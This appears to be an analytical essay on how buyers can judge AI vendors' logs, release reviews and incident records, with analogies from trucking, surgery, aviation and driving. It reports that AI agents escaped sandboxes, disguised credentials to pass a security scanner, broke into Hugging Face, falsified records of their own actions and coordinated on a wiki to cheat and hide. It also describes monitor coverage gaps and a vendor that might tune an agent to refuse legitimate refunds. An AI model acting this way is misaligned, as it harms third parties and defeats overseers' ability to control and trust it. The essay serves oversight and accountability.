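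Drivers did comply more after the mandate. Carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the working-hours rules, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, in MHL News, reports that the most serious violations fell by roughly 36% shortly after the mandate and by more than 50% once the government enforced it strictly. Small carriers still broke the rules more often than large ones.

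Over the same period, violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26% among single-truck carriers. The likely reason, which Scott gave in FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, is that the mandate had reduced productivity, so drivers tried to work faster. Criminologists call it offence displacement when people commit fewer of the offences that someone is watching for and more of the others. The shift may have been harmful overall, because earlier research had found that unsafe driving was much more strongly linked to fatal crashes than fatigue was.

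The effect on accidents is less certain. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that accidents rose 11.6% for independent owner-operators and 9% for carriers with two to 20 trucks. The university's summary of the published paper says only that crashes among small carriers did not decrease and may have increased.

National totals are weak evidence of the ELD mandate's effect on safety. The Truckers Report's *Whoops ELD mandate actually increases accidents unsafe driving behavior says report* gives averages of 1,717 truck accidents a week before the mandate, 1,912 during about three months of light enforcement, and 1,703 after that. But the period of light enforcement began in December, so winter roads could account for much of the rise. FreightWaves later noted that fatal crashes involving large trucks rose by 5.4% per mile travelled between 2016 and 2020. Neither comparison has a control group, and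 the second ends in the first year of the pandemic.

The government also forecast only a modest benefit. At 1,717 accidents a week, there would be about 89,000 a year, so preventing 1,844 would reduce the total by around 2% if both figures count the same kinds of crash. A study with less than nine months of data after the mandate could miss a benefit of that size. The study is therefore stronger evidence that some drivers became more reckless than that the devices prevented no crashes.

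Compulsory logging thus increased compliance with the rule that the devices measured, but did not visibly improve safety. An AI agent has no wages to protect, but its vendor has revenue to protect and could respond in much the same way. If the retailer's contract penalises the vendor for every wrongful refund in the log, the vendor may tune the agent to refuse customers who are owed money. The log would then show fewer wrongful refunds even though the service had got worse. The retailer would notice this only by tracking something outside the log, such as complaints from customers whose claims the agent refused.

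### Logging duties in the EU's AI Act

The European Union is introducing compulsory logging for AI systems that its AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risky situations and substantial changes to the system, and monitor its performance once it is in use. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act specifies that the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

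Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The organisations using the systems must also monitor them in operation. Article 12 does not require chained hashes or outside timestamps, or set a minimum share of alerts that people must review.

These duties do not bind anyone yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, a vendor that keeps logs to this standard does so voluntarily, which is weak evidence in its favour. Once the duties apply, a covered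 vendor's log will lose most of its value as evidence because the law will require it, as happened with published safety frameworks in California. The refund agent will probably fall outside the high-risk categories, so the retailer would have to write any logging duties into its contract.

### What OpenAI discloses about its monitoring

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes in unusual detail how the company monitors the agents it uses internally. OpenAI reports that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. The monitoring goes through four automated layers before people respond: probes that examine a model's activations, a model that acts as a reviewer, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

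Layers of monitoring can reduce false alarms, but they may also miss real cases. If each of four layers passes on only what it flags, and each flags 95% of the real cases that reach it, about 81% of real cases will reach a person. An outsider would therefore want the detection rate for the whole system as well as for its best layer.

OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat it. The audits may be the most informative of these for estimating a miss rate. Recorded incidents are ones somebody noticed, so a monitor may do better on them than on incidents nobody has found. An audit can check sessions the monitor passed as harmless. If auditors read 1,000 of these at random and found two that it should have flagged, a million such sessions would contain about 2,000 missed ones.

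The description is the company's own, but outsiders have examined an earlier version of the system. Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks with access to OpenAI's code, documents and staff. Their report for METR, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, described gaps in the monitoring in place on and before 21 July. METR estimated that the monitoring covered roughly 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). If bad acts were spread evenly across the traffic, and the other three steps had the illustrative rates used earlier, the system would catch between 27% and 34% of them.

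OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review, so METR's estimate doesn't measure the coverage that OpenAI described in October. For now, only OpenAI's own account supports that coverage. The company has also told METR that it has since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this. METR's estimate and OpenAI's claims both concern the company's internal agents, and OpenAI treats outside use of Astra separately. A retailer whose vendor builds on an OpenAI model therefore can't assume that the same monitoring covers its customers' conversations.

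The content of the logs is also changing. Many monitors read the reasoning a model writes as it works, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this visible reasoning is becoming a weaker record of what models are doing. OpenAI's study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) predicts that the trend will continue as models become more intelligent, although it relies on what it calls imperfect proxies. A vendor that stores all of its agent's reasoning may therefore have a less informative log next year, even if its logging practices stay the same. The payment processor's list of refunds avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the agent's account of its own work.

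## Reading release reviews and the power to stop

A log records only what an agent has already done. Whenever the refund agent's vendor builds a new version, it must decide whether to release it to customers. In a release review, someone can refuse, delay or restrict a model or feature before it is used. Any vendor can claim to hold these reviews, so the retailer needs to know whether the reviewers ever say no and what happens when they do.

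### How a release review works

The vendor sets its release criteria before anyone has seen test results. It might require a new version to pay no more than 2 of 1,000 fraudulent requests that testers plant. A vendor that sets the limit after the test can choose one the new version has already met.

The product team then submits evidence about the exact version it plans to ship, with the tools, filters and spending limits that customers will get. A reviewer with the authority to refuse the release weighs this evidence. Preferably, the reviewer's bonus doesn't depend on the launch date. The reviewer might also approve the release for only 5% of customers, or lower the refund cap from $50 to $20.

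Both sides must also be able to appeal a decision. A product manager who dislikes a refusal can usually reach the chief executive, so the retailer should ask who a safety engineer can appeal to after an approval. The vendor should also record which version it reviewed, the results, who decided, who objected and what conditions apply. Without that record, nobody can check later that the version on sale is the one that passed.

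The largest AI developers describe their reviews in their safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before deploying it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision, as *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains.

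Anthropic bases its procedure on a report about its models' risks, which it publishes every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. Staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, and at least one of the executives who receive these reports does not answer to that officer. This channel is for complaints about procedure, not appeals against release decisions.

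### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can check whether a company published its thresholds before running the tests, and whether a model could clearly fail them. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once included an example, doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. Zhu found that a later version dropped both the figure and the dates, although DeepMind described its capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement.

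Published documents also partly show who can overrule whom. The table combines the companies' documents with findings from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, whose evidence goes up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Who decides | What limits the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and a separate trust receive the decision; both must approve if it relies heavily on the risk that rivals' models pose anyway |
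| OpenAI | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Leadership can override the group |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | No known body can halt a release independently of executives |
| Meta | Company management | The framework gives the board no power over deployment |
| xAI | The framework names nobody | The framework sets up no advisory or oversight body |

None of the five clearly gives a safety body the power to stop a release against the chief executive's wishes. An executive can still refuse a release, but that executive is usually also responsible for revenue.

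Dates can show that a company changed its criteria shortly before a release. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025, according to Anthropic's list of versions. Under this version, the company's stricter security standard had to protect model weights from theft by fewer kinds of insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. OpenAI revised its framework on 15 April 2025 and released its o3 model the next day.

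A change to the release criteria matters most if the model would have failed under the old ones. OpenAI rated o3 below High in every category, so the new rules probably made little difference to its release. To judge the change for Opus 4, an outsider would need to know how well Anthropic could have stopped the insiders it had just excluded from its criteria.

### When reviewers never refuse

Suppose the refund agent's vendor has reviewed 20 versions and released them all. If the outcomes are independent, reviewers who stop 10% of candidates would pass all 20 about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). Reviewers kept for show would always pass all 20. The likelihood ratio is 0.12, so a retailer who started at even odds should put the probability that the review is real at about 11%. After only five releases, the ratio would be 0.59 and the probability 37%, so an unbroken run from a young company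 is much weaker evidence that its review is for show.

Reviewers may approve every candidate they see because teams have already withdrawn the weak ones, expecting them to be refused. If 10 of every 100 candidates deserve refusal and teams withdraw eight of those, the review has prevented most of the bad releases before it begins, and the reviewers refuse only two of the 92 candidates they see. They would then pass 20 in a row about 64% of the time, so such a run would lower the retailer's estimate only from 50% to 39%.

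To tell the two apart, the retailer could ask for a list of withdrawn candidates, with their test results and the dates of each decision. If teams fear the review, some of those candidates should have missed a criterion, and launch dates should have slipped while engineers fixed them. If the review is for show, some candidates will have launched despite missing a criterion. Records made at the time are better evidence than a list the vendor draws up on request. An outside evaluator could provide still better evidence by submitting a version with a known serious fault, without warning the reviewers, and seeing whether they stop it.

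A company can also stage a refusal by rejecting a product it never wanted to sell. It may even profit from calling a model too dangerous to release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hinted at this motive after Anthropic withheld Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, from the public in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) quotes him calling such warnings "incredible marketing." But Altman was talking about a competitor, and Anthropic did give up public sales of its strongest model. A company whose review was only for show would be less likely to do that.

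### Surgical checklists on paper and in use

Surgery offers a measured comparison between a check people adopted with support and one an authority required. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist works like a small release review. The team stops at three points (before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room) to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the count of sponges.

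Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, studied the introduction of a checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, rich and poor. They compared 3,733 patients before the checklist with 3,955 after it. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The share of patients who received all six of the safety steps the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%. But the study had no control hospitals, so it could not separate the checklist's effect from anything else that improved care during the same months, including any effect of staff knowing that researchers were watching them.

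Ontario then made its hospitals report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after adoption, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but chance could explain both changes. The confidence interval for deaths ran from a reduction of about 20% to a rise of about 3%, so the Ontario data are consistent with a modest benefit but not with the near-halving in the first study.

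Hospitals in Ontario reported using the checklist in nearly every operation. In *The Checklist Conundrum*, an editorial published alongside the study, the surgeon and patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the most likely reason for the result was that many teams had not really used the checklist. A team can tick the boxes in seconds without changing how its members talk to each other, which takes training and time. Alternatively, the first study may have overstated the effect. Ontario's death rate also started at less than half that of the eight hospitals, so there was less room to lower it.

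Urbach and colleagues used administrative records and did not watch operations, so their data cannot settle the dispute. Both explanations may be partly right. A patient choosing a hospital would have learned almost nothing from reported compliance, because nearly every hospital reported the same thing. A completed release checklist from an AI vendor deserves similar caution unless someone has watched the vendor use it.

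### A review delegated to the maker

The Boeing 737 MAX passed a review that had legal force. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner before airlines can fly it, but the law lets the agency delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. The FAA did so extensively for the MAX, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the House transportation committee.

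Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor. During development, its engineers raised the limit on how far the software could move the horizontal tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not send the FAA a safety assessment that reflected the change, so key officials relied on a description of a weaker system than the one that flew. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

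The employees who did the FAA's work remained on Boeing's payroll. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA's analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had the power to ground the MAX but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the plane only after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so.

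A passenger could not have learned any of this from a certificate alone. A buyer with more access could have asked who did the work and whether the approved system was the one in service, and both questions also apply to AI.

### Releases that went ahead and releases that stopped

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 raised the second question in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model before release and, in six hours of expert work, found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own testing campaigns confirmed this. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration, Transformer reports, and OpenAI released the model anyway. The safeguards may well have been sound, but the outside evidence was about an earlier version.

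OpenAI at least responded publicly to that finding. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 179 significant adverse findings by outside evaluators between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response that the company linked to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, so the share they ignored may be lower. But outsiders have little evidence that bad results change what companies do.

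Governments forced some of the delays in 2026. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its June release, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*), then released it to the public on 9 July. Such delays are evidence that governments could stop these companies, but not that the companies' own reviewers would have.

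OpenAI's internal pause is more informative about the company itself. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught how the model would behave in use. In one case, staff told it to post its results only to an internal channel, but a public benchmark's instructions said to submit them to a public site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and submitted them publicly. In another case, it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions.

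OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep track of instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can interrupt a session. Then it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

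This account raises the probability that people at OpenAI can stop a model, because it describes a particular stop and gives embarrassing reasons for it. It also shows that the first review let through a model that needed stopping. A judge should move only so far, though, because the pause affected only internal users and OpenAI lost no sales. The company also gave no detection rates, and outsiders heard about the pause only after it had ended.

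Astra, which was still in development, posed a harder test. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

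By 18 August OpenAI had also disclosed a two-week pause in some training and put its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety. That is consistent with July's account if the earlier pause stopped only use of the model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the large run resumed on 28 August under new requirements. OpenAI later released the model.

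Holding back a flagship model's training is costly, so this is better evidence than the July pause. Its trigger is less clear. *Path to Astra* says the two-week pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, while OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to it. The trigger matters because a company that stops after an embarrassing accident may not stop when a test result crosses a safety limit and nobody outside the company has noticed.

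Anthropic did not announce a similar pause. It said its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is a version of the innocent explanation for reviewers who never refuse, and it could be true. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also disclosed evidence that its own models breached real-world systems during evaluations. An outsider would therefore want to see which safeguards were running during those evaluations before accepting Anthropic's explanation.

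### Why companies rewrote their frameworks

OpenAI announced in August that it was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, now that its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds. It said that most of the document dated from 2023 and that it was tightening its standards as models grew more capable. Anyone judging a system's safety should be wary when a company rewrites a rule just as the rule starts to restrict it, even though the new rule may well be better.

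The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index describes how four leading companies backed away from their pledges to pause. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending partly on competitors. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but that its 2025 revision allowed it to consider releasing one with "critical risk" if another laboratory had already released a similar model. The index's reviewers also judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had backslid on its commitments.

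Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panellists share its concerns. Its reviewers might therefore read an ambiguous change as a retreat. But Zhu used a different method, a clause-by-clause comparison, and also found mostly weakening. Companies' accounts did not identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the weakenings, since the people who write the announcements may be more interested in what is new.

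Anthropic has given the fullest defence of its changes. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy defined capability levels and the protections each would require, and included a commitment to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring that policy. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

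The current policy adds the argument that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The institute's reviewers object that if every company makes its caution depend on the others, all the companies have a reason to lower their standards.

The first and third reasons describe real difficulties, and Anthropic changed the policy openly, before it had reached the higher levels. But an unsafe company could make the argument about competition as easily as a safe one, so the argument is almost no evidence either way. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison for most revisions, but not for this one, its largest. Zhu counted 86 material changes in the revision, and Anthropic's account did not mention 27 of them even in general terms.

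The new wording also makes the policy harder to test from outside. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead of its rivals with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In other cases it "would strongly consider" a pause, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it has done so. Other promises in the policy are easier to check. Anthropic must publish its risk reports on schedule, so outsiders can notice when one is late. It must also release any new version of the policy by the day it takes effect and hire a third party about once a year to review whether it followed its main procedures.

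## Reading an incident history

Once the refund agent is on sale, it begins to build up a record. The retailer could ask each vendor how many incidents it had last year, meaning events in which the agent caused harm or nearly did. The vendor with the lower number looks safer, but it may only be worse at noticing incidents or less willing to admit them:

reported incidents = true incidents × chance of detection × chance of reporting

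Suppose one vendor had 100 incidents, detected 80% of them and reported 75% of those it detected, for a total of 60 reports. Another had 300 incidents, detected 40% and reported 25% of those, for a total of 30. The safer vendor reported twice as many incidents because it reported 60% of those it had, while the other reported only 10%.

A change over time is just as ambiguous. If the second vendor installs a monitor that detects 20% of incidents, its count will double to 60 without any more harm occurring. If it also halves its true incidents to 150, the count will stay at 30 even though the agent is much safer. Serious incidents are usually harder to hide than minor ones, so when minor reports rise and serious ones don't, the company has probably become more candid or more observant. A buyer who drops vendors for reporting minor incidents gives other vendors a reason to stop reporting them.

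The retailer can sometimes estimate the true number of wrongful refunds by comparing those customers reported with those the vendor's monitor flagged. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish and checking how many in the next catch are marked. If the monitor had already flagged half of the wrongful refunds that customers reported, it may have caught about half of them all, so 40 flagged in total would mean about 80 wrongful refunds. The true number is probably higher, because subtle errors tend to escape both the customers and the monitor.

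The retailer also needs to know how much each agent was used. Sixty incidents in 10 million sessions is a much lower rate than 30 in 1 million.

### What a clean record can prove

Some vendors will report no incidents. Even if the retailer could be sure that none had happened, the agent might still be capable of failures too rare to have shown up yet.

Let p be the chance that a single use ends in a serious failure. If uses are independent, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)^n. To get a 95% upper limit, the judge looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

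(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, after a million clean sessions the retailer can be 95% confident that the agent fails in no more than about 3 sessions per million. At that rate, the next hundred million sessions could still contain about 300 failures, though the true number may be far lower, or even zero.

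The rule also assumes that future sessions will resemble past ones, which is often false for AI. Vendors update the model periodically, and each update restarts the count. At 10,000 sessions a day, a version that lasts a month gets 300,000 sessions, so even a clean record for that version can't bring the upper limit below 1 in 100,000, however long the product has been on sale. If an update is small, some of the previous version's record may still count, but the retailer would first need evidence that the update was small.

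Customers also find new uses for a product that its incident history doesn't cover. An agent may have answered a million questions about deliveries without ever changing a customer's bank details. A record from low-stakes work may also be a poor guide to higher-stakes work. While the payment software rejects refunds above $50, fraudsters have little reason to spend a week attacking the agent, and the agent never gets an opportunity to move $50,000. If the retailer raises the cap, fraudsters will probably behave differently, and the model might too.

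### Driverless cars as the good case

The rule of three can also be worked backwards to find how much experience a safety claim needs. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) makes this kind of calculation for driverless cars. Americans suffered about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. Some other demonstrations would take hundreds of billions of miles. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive these distances. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before the public began using them.

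In the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on a system-safety mailing list, a reliability researcher considered this framing unrealistic because nobody develops a car without taking abundant precautions. The researcher thought it more useful to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence that engineers already had, but still valued such calculations because people continue to claim great safety on far too little evidence.

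Waymo has now covered nearly the distance in that example by carrying passengers in driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, regardless of fault, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, it reports a 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the long-run average over that distance could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 9, but even 9 would be a reduction of roughly 85%.

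This record is unusually informative because Waymo knows how far its cars have driven, US rules require it to report crashes, and human drivers provide a baseline. Waymo makes the comparison itself and has a commercial interest in the result, but other researchers can check its crash counts against the federal reports.

The record still has limits. It combines several years of software versions. It is also weak evidence about driving in snow, because 89% of the miles come from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. And it is too short to settle much about deaths, because the fleet has driven slightly less than the 275 million miles that would be needed even if there had been no deaths.

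Most AI agents have no comparable record, but the retailer could build a small one. It could count sessions, get refund records from its payment processor, and compare the agent's error rate with that of the staff who used to do the job. An insurer covering an agent that can move a bank's reserves has no such baseline, because the event it is insuring against may never have happened at any bank.

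### Texas City and the wrong kind of incident

A company can also measure one kind of incident carefully and miss the kind that matters most. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

BP had been tracking injuries to individual workers, and the refinery's rate was low. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, later concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates at its American refineries for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls and strains, which a company can reduce with better training and protective equipment. Explosions depend more on the condition of pipes, gauges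 and alarms.

Explosions are also too rare for their absence to prove much. A badly run refinery with a 2% chance of a major explosion each year has about an 82% chance of going ten years without one (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82). BP's managers could have learned more from near misses. The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that the same vent stack had released flammable vapour several times in the previous decade.

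For the refund agent, a low rate of wrongful refunds is like a low rate of falls, in that it is good evidence about everyday losses but poor evidence about whether the agent might get into the payment system. The retailer should also ask how often the agent has tried to use a password nobody gave it, exceed its cap or reach a system outside its task.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the public record

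AI developers also have near misses, and outsiders usually hear about them late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The episode is useful for judging the public record because OpenAI later published a detailed chronology, which readers can compare with what outsiders knew on each date.

Outsiders already had some warning that AI agents might exceed their instructions. METR's June 2026 progress report rated a series of incidents by how far agents knowingly went beyond their instructions and how much they did to hide it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that in April an early version of Anthropic's Mythos broke out of an isolated system when a researcher challenged it to, and then went further than the researcher had asked. But the public had no sign that OpenAI's agents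 were doing anything similar that summer.

The middle column of this table comes from OpenAI's technical report on the break-in.

| Date (2026) | Inside OpenAI | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board and notices forbidden internet access | Nothing |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to the hacking test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | Nothing |
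| 5–7 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, apply fixes, and let testing resume | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Nobody notices the agents breaking into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Nobody has connected the agents with Hugging Face | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to the agents and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI describes a separate escape by another model |
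| 21 July | The investigation continues | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports |

In late May, OpenAI's agents in unrelated training work used other people's credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. A judge who checked the record on 10 July would still have found no report of the company's agents trespassing on anyone else's systems, partly because detection was weak and partly because people who saw a problem didn't recognise its importance. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the outage in early July did not know the significance of what the agents were telling one another. Detection in the reporting equation therefore has to include someone understanding what the alert means.

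Hugging Face, the victim, made the first disclosure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an autonomous system of AI agents and said the company did not know which model powered the agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI deserves some credit for announcing its role within about a day of discovering it, but the announcement is weak evidence of candour. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so even a secretive company might have decided to speak first. OpenAI (2026) also used flattering wording when it wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The later chronology shows that the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems and came three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

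OpenAI's August report is better evidence of candour, because it includes the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, which outsiders would have struggled to learn about any other way. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents, which makes it harder to judge how much the instructions contributed to their behaviour.

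### What the outside investigation added

OpenAI also let in outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at the company and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

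The investigators also concluded that the agents could already produce passing answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. This corrected OpenAI's statement in July that the agents were after the test's solutions. Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway. This is evidence about alignment as well as security, since better barriers would have stopped the attack without changing what the agents were willing to do.

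In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. This is another reason to have the payment software write the log instead of the agent. The agents also recruited one another, so their failures were far from independent, and thousands of clean sessions by agents working alone would have been a poor guide to what hundreds would do together.

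OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and it could redact non-public material. The investigators did not examine the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or how well the company had responded. Outsiders therefore depend mostly on OpenAI's account of what its staff knew in May and June. There were so many long transcripts that the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", to read them. According to The Decoder, METR has since argued that investigators of such incidents should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour.

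### What came out afterwards

OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible and expanded its monitoring of internal agents. On 28 July, it said it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the break-in. It also mentioned a few cases in which its models had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services.

Reuters reported another incident on 4 September. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* described more than 15,000 edits that AI agents had made to a German wiki for programmers, beginning in May. The agents had used the wiki to exchange advice on cheating at their tasks and hiding what they did. Independent researchers found the edits in late August by searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for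 weeks.

OpenAI confirmed the incident after the Reuters report. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company considered it similar to cases it had already disclosed and argued that the industry lacked a standard for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI promised to publish a reporting framework within weeks.

The 28 July statement may still have been accurate. OpenAI might not have known about the wiki by then, and editing a public website is less serious than breaking into a company. But readers would have been wrong to infer from the statement that nothing else of interest had happened. The wiki is also a better test of OpenAI's candour than the break-in, because no victim had traced the activity to the company, which left it freer to choose whether to disclose it. If Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki for weeks.

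Other developers' records are no easier to compare. When KQED reported on the break-in in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed failures to contain a model. A buyer who counted incidents would have rated them less safe than every company that had disclosed nothing. Mission Local reports that by September Meta had also publicised an incident in which its AI gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. Meta may have been no more dangerous in September than in July.

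### What California and the EU collect

A law that requires reporting can make it more likely, but only for the incidents the law covers. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers of the most powerful models to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident". The term broadly covers death, injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception by a model outside an evaluation.

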